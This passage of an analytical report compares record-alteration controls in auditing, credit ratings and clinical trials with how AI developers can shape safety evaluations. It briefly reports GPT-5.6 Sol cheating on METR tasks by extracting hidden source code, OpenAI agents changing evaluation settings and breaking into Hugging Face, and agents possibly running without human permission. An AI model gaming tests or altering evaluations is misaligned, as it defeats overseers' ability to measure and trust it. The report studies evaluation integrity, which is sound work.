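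The PCAOB began an inquiry into the Gol audit in October 2013, and Deloitte Brazil gave it the altered papers too. In 2015 investigators were still questioning witnesses about the papers, unaware that they were false. That October they confronted do Prado with evidence that someone had altered two presentations to Gol's audit committee. He denied it, but the firm compared the two sets of papers and admitted the 70 changes.

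Some of the firm's leaders kept claiming that the other audit was clean. Investigators then pointed out that its electronic files had modification dates well after the audit file had closed. By then, a partner who had helped rewrite the Gol papers had given investigators recordings made on his phone. In one, a senior partner responsible for compliance told him to remove any evidence from his computer and office.

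Deloitte Brazil kept the original Gol papers, so the rule against deleting them had in a sense worked, but the firm gave inspectors an altered set. If it had lodged a hash of the Gol file with the PCAOB on the closing date, the altered papers would have failed to match on the first day of the inspection. Backdating the clock would not have helped, because the files on the new CDs would still have had a different hash. *AS 1215* does not require firms to lodge a hash, and adding that requirement would cost them very little.

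The firm paid $8 million, then the largest penalty the PCAOB had imposed, or about $1,600 for each of Deloitte's 5,000 employees in Brazil (PCAOB, 2016). It also had to accept an outside monitor and stop taking new clients covered by the PCAOB until it had fixed its quality controls. The PCAOB sanctioned twelve individuals, including do Prado, whom it banned permanently (PCAOB, 2016). A former head of the firm who had agreed to keep misleading the investigators received a five-year ban and a $35,000 fine (PCAOB, 2017).

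On the same day as the Brazilian settlement, the PCAOB (2016) announced sanctions against Deloitte's Mexican firm for repeatedly closing its audit files late between 2011 and 2015. It said the delays had increased the risk of improper changes. It also sanctioned two former partners and another auditor there for violations that included altering papers from the audit of a mining company.

In the Brazil and KPMG cases, auditors altered their own evidence to protect opinions they had already published. There is no mention in the orders of a client asking for the changes. Separating auditors further from the companies they audit would therefore have done little to prevent them.

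### Moody's and the rating that stayed the same

In the summer of 2006 the rating agency Moody's built a computer model for a new kind of debt, the constant proportion debt obligation. The notes promised investors a high fixed return, which the issuer tried to earn by selling insurance against companies' defaults. Moody's gave the first ones its top rating, Aaa, that September. The SEC (2010) reported on what happened when the model turned out to be wrong.

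In January 2007 a Moody's analyst in New York investigated why the agency's model disagreed with an investment bank's and found a coding error. The error had raised the model's results for eleven note issues by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, the steps on the agency's scale. Investors held just under $1 billion of those notes. Moody's corrected the model on 12 February but did not change the ratings.

The rating committee, which met in France and Britain, voted on 27 April to leave the ratings unchanged. Its members thought the notes were performing well, so they could not justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad press, about investors who had relied on the ratings, and about proving a competitor's criticism right. One member had written in January that he or she would rather minimise the effect on ratings than allow "a hint that the model has a bug".

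Moody's own principles barred it from refraining from a rating decision because of the decision's effect on the company. An auditor comparing the January and May ratings would have found no change. But the evaluators now had a better result from their own method, and people with a stake in the outcome decided not to use it. Keeping a rating after such a discovery is as much an after-the-fact decision as changing it, and the reason needs to be recorded in either case.

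The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing market movements. The file would have shown a dated change with a plausible explanation, but the SEC concluded that the explanation effectively concealed the earlier failure to downgrade. In May 2008 the *Financial Times* revealed the error from internal documents. Moody's investigated, admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers. The SEC brought no fraud case because it was unsure whether American law applied to a European committee's decision about notes sold in Europe.

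### What rating agencies must now record

*Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires credit rating agencies registered with the SEC to keep records showing which analysts worked on each current rating, who approved it, and the date of every change since the first rating. If a model played a substantial part in rating a product backed by a pool of assets, the agency must also record the reason for any material difference between the final rating and the model's result.

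Griffin and Tang measured the gap between one agency's model and the ratings it gave. The rule requiring agencies to explain such gaps covers only asset-backed products, so it doesn't require a committee to explain why it departed from its model on an ordinary company's bonds. The explanations stay in the agency's files, and the SEC can request them but investors cannot. Agencies generally have to keep these records for only three years, less than half as long as auditors must keep theirs.

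Agencies must keep emails about starting, maintaining or changing a rating, which would cover the message about the bug. They don't have to keep drafts, so if an early draft of a committee memo recommended a downgrade and the final version didn't, only the final version could survive, unless somebody had emailed about the change.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–8* (2020) deals more directly with the Moody's problem. An agency must promptly publish a notice on its website if it finds a significant model error that could change current ratings. Under this rule, the committee's silence would itself have been a breach. But the agency still judges whether an error is significant, and a committee worried about its reputation would be tempted to decide that it wasn't. In 2010 Congress also gave American courts clear authority over fraud cases where conduct abroad has foreseeable substantial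 effects in the United States.

Another rule bars people involved in sales or marketing from taking part in ratings, and bars analysts from letting sales considerations influence their ratings. Courthouse News' *SEC Wants Chinese Wall at Credit Rating Agencies* describes the proposed rule, which Congress had ordered to limit the influence of business concerns. The version the SEC adopted in 2014 allows exemptions for small agencies and lets the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for breaking the rule.

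This separates people inside the agency but not the agency from its customers. A bank that wants a rating still chooses and pays the agency, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows this if the agency discloses the conflict and has written procedures for managing it. The agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. It may do so for a client that supplied 9%, even though losing that client would still hurt the agency. Factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors under the old rules.

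The rules partly make up for this by helping competitors check each other's work. An agency that a bank pays to rate an asset-backed product must list the deal on a website open to other registered agencies, and the bank must promise to give them the same information. A competitor can then publish its own rating. If it uses the information for ten or more deals in a year, it must rate at least a tenth of them to keep its access. Nobody pays for these ratings, so agencies have little reason to produce many more than required.

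### Clinical trials

In clinical trials, "sponsor" is already the term for the drug company or other body that sets up the trial. The evaluator is the *investigator*, the doctor who runs the trial at a hospital and records what happens to each patient. If an investigator records that a patient's tumour did not shrink, a sponsor that hopes to sell the drug might prefer a different entry.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. They require computer systems to keep an automatic, time-stamped audit trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. Organizations must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available to FDA inspectors. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as approval or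 authorship.

As written, the audit-trail requirement is stricter than the auditing standard because it covers every change from the first entry, not only additions after a closing date, but it does not require a reason for each change. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use its discretion in enforcing several parts of the regulation, including this requirement, though it would continue to enforce other rules on accurate records.

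The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, adopted a new edition of its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), in January 2025. The guideline says that audit trails should show the original entry, later changes and, where appropriate, the reasons for them. It also says that nobody should switch the trail off, and that people should modify it only in rare cases, such as when it includes a patient's personal details by mistake, and should log what they did and why.

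The guideline also limits what sponsors can do to investigators' data, which are often in a database that the sponsor or its contractor runs. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, and the investigator should have access to them throughout. The sponsor should not change data entered by an investigator or patient unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it in advance. Sponsors should also ask investigators to endorse their data at agreed points in the trial. Under a similar rule, whoever replaced Martin Phillips's assessment at the EPA would have needed his consent first.

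Many trials are also protected by blinding, which inspectors and auditors lack. In a double-blind trial, neither the patient nor the investigator knows who is getting the drug and who a dummy pill. Somebody who changed a patient's result before the treatment assignments were revealed would have little to gain, because they could not tell whether the change would help or hurt the drug. By contrast, a director who changes a school's grade always knows which school it is. In a trial, the risk is greater once the assignments are known, which is why the guideline calls for restricting editing access before the data go to the analysts.

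The guideline's force depends on the regulators who adopt it, and its provisions are mostly worded with "should". The FDA treats it as guidance. An investigator whom the sponsor pays might agree to a change too readily, or initially enter a false result, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Inspectors can catch some of this by comparing the database with the hospital's patient notes, which the sponsor does not hold.

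### The rules side by side

| | Auditing | Credit rating | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the original | The audit firm, for seven years | The agency or a custodian it hires, generally for three years | The investigator holds patients' notes, and the trial database is often the sponsor's |
| Who may change it | The firm may add to a closed file but not delete | The agency may change a rating but must keep the dated history | The investigator's team, or the sponsor with the investigator's prior agreement |
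| What the record must show | Who did the work and when, contrary evidence, and the date, author and reason for late additions | Analysts, approver, dates of changes, and reasons for departing from a model on asset-backed products | Who changed what and when, the earlier value, and reasons where appropriate |
| Who inspects | PCAOB | SEC | FDA and other national regulators |

Of the three fields, only clinical trials have rules that routinely leave part of the evidence with someone other than the organisation that might want to change it. A PCAOB inspector has to rely on the file the audit firm hands over, a weakness that Deloitte Brazil exploited.

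As with the public bodies, the known cases do not show how often people exploit it. An undetected alteration can also improve the official figures. If the partner at KPMG had not become suspicious in 2017, the 2016 inspections would have been taken as proof that the firm had improved. The PCAOB might have recommended the two reviewed bank audits to others as models.

This makes good inspection results harder to interpret. The PCAOB (2026) found serious deficiencies in 8 of the 64 KPMG audits it inspected in 2025, or 12.5%, compared with 46% in 2013. It also found lapses in how the firm retained audit documents. There is no sign that anyone tampered with these audits, and KPMG may have become better at auditing, but tampering could also produce a low deficiency rate.

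The cases that did come to light also involved many people. In Brazil, at least a dozen people took part or helped cover it up, and one of them was recording the others. At KPMG, somebody had to warn the audit partners, and the warning made one of them suspect that the firm had confidential information. Internal documents about the error at Moody's reached a newspaper. By contrast, a partner who rewrites one working paper ten days after the report, before the file closes, needs no help and doesn't have to date or explain the change.

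## Where an AI developer can change an evaluation result

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, called *developers* here, also run most of the tests for whether those systems are dangerous. Like the audit firms, they hold the evidence behind their own ratings.

Each developer publishes a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The framework commits the company to act when a model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) crosses a threshold. The rating is the finding that a model has or has not crossed one. Most evaluators work for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. The developer decides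 when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they test.

A developer gains from high scores on tests of coding or conversation, which help sell the product, but from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because crossing a threshold brings extra safeguards and perhaps a delay.

### From model to published report

| Step | Who usually decides | What someone could change once a result is known |
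|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | Report another version's score |
| Prompts and tools | Whoever runs the test | Run it again with a stronger or weaker set-up |
| Test runs | Whoever runs the test | Drop tasks or repeat runs |
| Scoring | Whoever runs the test | Count doubtful attempts differently |
| Danger threshold | Developer | Reword the threshold |
| Internal sign-off | Developer's senior staff | Reject or rewrite the evaluators' conclusion |
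| Published report | Developer, or an outside evaluator under contract | Withhold, shorten or redact it |

It matters which version of a model the developer shares with evaluators, because some versions refuse dangerous requests that others answer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails, for its evaluation (METR, 2026). An evaluator who received only the final version could mistake a refusal for an inability to answer.

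Unlike a school, a model can be stored, so a developer can let somebody test the same version again. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so a modest difference between two tests proves little. The developer normally keeps the stored copy and can refuse access to it.

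### How far scoring can move a result

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR has the model attempt many software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when log *t* equals *a*/*b*.

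GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the cheating. The table also gives METR's published figures for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model | Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min |
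| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Drop seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Use OpenAI's own Codex tools | Under 1 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as failure (standard method) | 11.3 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discard the cheating attempts | 71 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as success | Over 270 h |

For the earlier model, these choices made little difference to the conclusion because METR's margin of error ran from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. The Codex figure is only a rough comparison because METR could not run those tools on exactly the same tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the longest tasks, so the 71-hour estimate had a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

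METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its competitors partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who wanted the model to look safe could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully said it came from the standard method, while one who wanted it to look powerful could have defended a higher figure.

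Dropping the seven faulty tasks has the same flaw as the old re-marking rule in New York. METR had looked for faults mainly in runs that the model failed, so removing the faulty tasks could hardly lower the score. METR therefore called the procedure "highly biased" and kept the original figure as its main result. Removing the same tasks also raised the score of the previous model, GPT-5, by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

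METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also relied on assurances from OpenAI. The company told METR, for example, that it had not suppressed the model's relevant capabilities and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said it had assumed these assurances were true and had not verified them. If one of them had been false, METR's conclusion could have been wrong even though every score was recorded correctly.

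The system under test may itself alter an evaluation. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had changed evaluation settings.

### Who signs off

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether the results cross a threshold. Under version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Rejecting a recommendation that stayed on file would be an override, but if the leaders persuaded the group to submit a different one, the file might show complete agreement, like the records of the World Bank's three reviewers.

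At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the responsible scaling officer oversees the safety framework. Sam McCandlish holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is also a co-founder, so he has a personal stake in the company's success. He may be harder to bully than a junior employee, but he lacks the separation from the company that an outside official would have.

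Outside evaluators can give their own opinion on whether a model has reached a developer's threshold. METR, for example, did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, but the decision remains OpenAI's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. Contracts vary between assessments, and their terms are rarely public.

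### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best evidence on selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots on which developers want high scores. The site shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. The method assumes that the scores on the leaderboard are a fair sample of those the chatbots earned.

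*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the Arena had let a small group of developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

The benefit of testing several versions comes partly from luck. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and their scores scatter randomly around the same true value, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score will on average be about 31 points above that value. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. Singh and colleagues also entered several private versions in the real Arena and found large gains even when the models were identical or nearly so. The Arena's operators disputed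 parts of the analysis.

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, are the best-known example. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before the release. Meta's announcement gave an Arena score for a model called Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta noted this in the announcement, but the Arena's operators said it should have been clearer.

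Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests. LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team and had disagreed with the company's direction, so his account alone would not be conclusive. But it fits what the Arena's operators found, and Al-Dahle's denial does not contradict it, because a company can choose the version that scores best on each test without training on the questions.

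Publishing only some of the results did not require anyone to alter a score. The Arena may have recorded every version's score correctly, and an audit trail of the published score would show no problem. If every version had been listed publicly at the start of its test, readers could have seen that there were 27 entries and only one or two results.

The choice of which models to count can also change a safety figure. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 estimated that the company's AI progress had recently sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9 on the same index and explained that it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures are well within each other's margin of error, and the newer models may not have been ready for the earlier report.

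### Approval and redaction of outside reports

METR is unusually open about what developers can do to its reports before publication. Its terms have varied a good deal.

| Evaluation | Developer's power | What METR disclosed about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Review before publication | Three kinds of detail removed, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Review and approval, with a legal right to block some conclusions | No changes that METR considered problematic |
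| Four developers (February to March 2026) | No approval of the public report, but a right to redact and to withdraw silently | Some supporting details removed |
| Anthropic's AI research (November 2026) | Right to redact anything non-public | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed the cuts for GPT-5 in an online comment: details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. All of these could plausibly be confidential.

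OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR described an informal understanding that the staff were checking for confidential information and not judging conclusions about safety, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It still defended the arrangement, arguing that developers share more technical detail when they can check that none of it will leak.

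In early 2026 METR tried a looser arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make these operations hard to shut down. The companies received a draft a week before publication and had no right to approve the report.

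Any of the companies could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and the public would not have been told, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it access to their models and free use of them, and a company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

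The heaviest redactions came in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR was free to publish these overall conclusions, but Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful in reaching them.

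Anthropic described the cuts as removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from McCandlish, who said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give others a roadmap for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

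The explanation for the cuts is credible, because competitors would want a list of the methods that doubled a company's rate of progress. But it could also justify cutting almost any evidence about how the company works, so readers cannot tell whether a cut was necessary or only spared the company embarrassment. They have to rely on METR, which saw the uncut material.

Unlike the inspector general's office at USAID, METR told readers about the cuts. It had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's summary. METR admitted that the public had to trust its judgment far more than was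 ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite Anthropic's power to redact. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. METR published a separate review after Anthropic revised the report, so readers can compare its opinions of the two versions. In the updated review, METR also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

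### Rewriting the safety frameworks

A developer can also leave every score unchanged and change the threshold the score has to exceed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers disclosed such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one since the 2024 Seoul summit, along with each company's account of its revisions. Seven of the twelve had at least two labelled versions.

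Zhu traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the company will, should or may do something, through twelve revisions. Zhu called a change *material* if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how firmly it bound the company. Changing "must" to "may" is material, but correcting a typo is not.

Zhu then read the company's account of each revision and asked whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts named only the general kind of commitment. Someone who learned that a company had "made safeguard requirements less prescriptive", for instance, would still have to find the altered requirement. Zhu therefore calculated two rates:

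strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Companies had said nothing about 118 of 392 material changes and had only partly announced another 134. The lenient rate of undisclosed changes counts only the first group and is 30%, while the strict rate counts both and is 64% (252/392).

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
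|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

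These rates cover only eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. The totals also leave out five other revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu scored these as having no silent changes, so including them would lower the rates.

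Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The figure is the same without the commitments that moved. Counting the 173 new commitments the companies added, just under half of all material changes loosened a commitment. Companies were quieter about loosening commitments than about tightening them, with a strict rate of 70% for loosening and 52% for tightening.

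In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version asked for a large acceleration over the pace of 2020–2024 and gave a doubling as an example. The new one dropped the example and compares progress only with "historical rates". The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows why the wording matters. Under the old wording, a company that measured a twofold speed-up over 2020–2024 rates would have found it hard to deny crossing the threshold. Under the new wording, it could argue about what counts as substantial and which years count as historical. DeepMind may have had a technical reason for the change, since a fixed baseline goes out of date.

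Anthropic's largest revision, in 2026, is the only one since version 2.2 that came without a redline. Zhu found that 58 of its 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic was open about the general direction, and its announcement explained at length why it was loosening commitments to act alone. The employee who led the revision took significant responsibility for it in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. By contrast, none of the World Bank's staff publicly gave reasons when they applied a new scoring rule early.

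Developers also replaced nine files at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. Two of these replacements were material. They are the closest thing in the study to an alteration, because readers who downloaded the document before the change would have different rules from those who downloaded it afterwards, under the same name. Zhu could detect the replacements only because old copies survived, many of them in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. The published collection includes a hash of each file, so nobody can now change those copies unnoticed.

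Zhu's figures depend heavily on how the coding was done, and a language model did most of it. Claude helped with the first pass, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Other runs of Claude checked the results, but no second person coded anything independently. Two different Claude models largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was much lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On a sample of 50 commitments, they put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

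Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Its two revisions have a combined strict rate of 62%, close to the overall 64%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The rates also depend on how finely you divide a document. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. There is no similar figure for frameworks in other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

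The study contains no evaluation results, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. A loosened threshold is a post-hoc change to a rating only if a model had already been tested against it, or if the company at least knew roughly what the test would show. California and the European Union require developers to explain why they revised a framework, but the explanation need not list every commitment that changed.

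### No documented alteration of a safety rating

None of these sources documents a developer replacing an evaluator's safety rating and hiding the original. The Arena scores measure popularity with users, METR's conclusions were published in its own words, and Zhu's changes were to rules, not ratings. Evidence comparable to the EPA's emails or the World Bank's unlocked tables would have to come from inside a developer.

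The closest case is METR's comparison of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An understatement could come from someone toning down a draft, but also from caution, older data or honest disagreement about the amount of acceleration, which METR itself could only narrow to between 1.3 and 3 times.

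The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Deloitte Brazil's false papers went undetected through an inspection and two years of an inquiry by a regulator that could demand documents. METR could not demand documents from the companies it assessed. In most internal evaluations, the developer also holds the only copy of the evaluators' first written conclusion, which anyone looking for an altered rating would need.

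## Controls on evaluations of AI systems

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models over the internet, shortly before release. They could see how a model answered their questions, but not how the developer monitored it, what work the developer gave it, or how the developer decided it was safe enough. In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access close to an employee's. They have some separation from the developer because they answer to a different employer. But they work in its building, on its computers and at its invitation, so in some ways they depend on it more than someone who tests a released model from home.

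### Employee-like access

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would use internal systems, interview staff, and read records such as test transcripts, incident reports and the reasons for past release decisions. The developer would have to provide anything else they asked for or give them a specific reason for refusing.

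Embedded evaluators could use their access to find ratings that were changed after the fact. Suppose a safety team first concluded that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but the published report put it just below. Someone who had only the report would see no sign of the change. An embedded evaluator could read the test transcripts, ask the people who ran the tests what they had concluded, and request the earlier drafts.

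Charnock and colleagues want evaluators stationed at AI developers continuously, just as the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. A company that commissions one-off reviews may time them for when it expects good results. But evaluators and staff who share an office for years may not want to embarrass each other, so the paper proposes that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

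The evaluators and the developer would agree on the terms before the work starts. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep *editorial control*, the right to decide what goes in it. The developer could point out factual errors and redact sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

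Limiting redactions to sensitive passages still requires someone to decide which passages are sensitive, and a company can describe much of its work as a trade secret. The evaluators' statement about the redactions may protect readers better than this limit, because the developer has no say in it.

Charnock and colleagues also considered an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, and it would improve on METR's terms in early 2026, which let a company withdraw without the public ever knowing. But a company could use the clause to suppress the report that people most needed to see, and they conclude that developers should not be able to block findings.

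Evaluators would report serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the response. If the problem remained, the evaluators would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want a government body to eventually be the next step, but expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Escalation works best when a middle manager has blocked a finding that the company's leaders would want to know about. At the World Bank in 2017, the pressure came from the top, so reporting it upwards would have achieved little.

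### Three pilots

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risk of humans losing control of AI, carried out the first embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues describe two of them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers another, at OpenAI.

| Pilot (2026) | Length | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Three weeks | One from METR | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents |
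| OpenAI, July and August, on its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face | Six days on site, after planning for two | Two from METR and one from Redwood | Records of the agents' activity, but no use of the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |
| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August, on its monitoring of agents | Three weeks | One each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices |

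These small teams had a lot to read. In the Hugging Face investigation, there was so much that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. METR got better terms from Anthropic by November.

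The pilots showed that a developer can give outside evaluators access and that they can find faults. They were a weaker test of whether the terms protect evaluators' findings, because that becomes clear only when a developer badly wants a finding changed.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each will examine. METR, for example, will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is between that of an evaluator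 and a contractor.

Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommended two months earlier.

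Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had softened an internal finding, Apollo could look for the earlier draft and, if it found one, report the change. If the draft no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement that affected its conclusions. The rule stops gossip from reaching the public as fact, but it also means that an employee's word alone can never expose an alteration. At the EPA, for example, the scientists' word started the investigation.

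Apollo will also need OpenAI's involvement before it can speak substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

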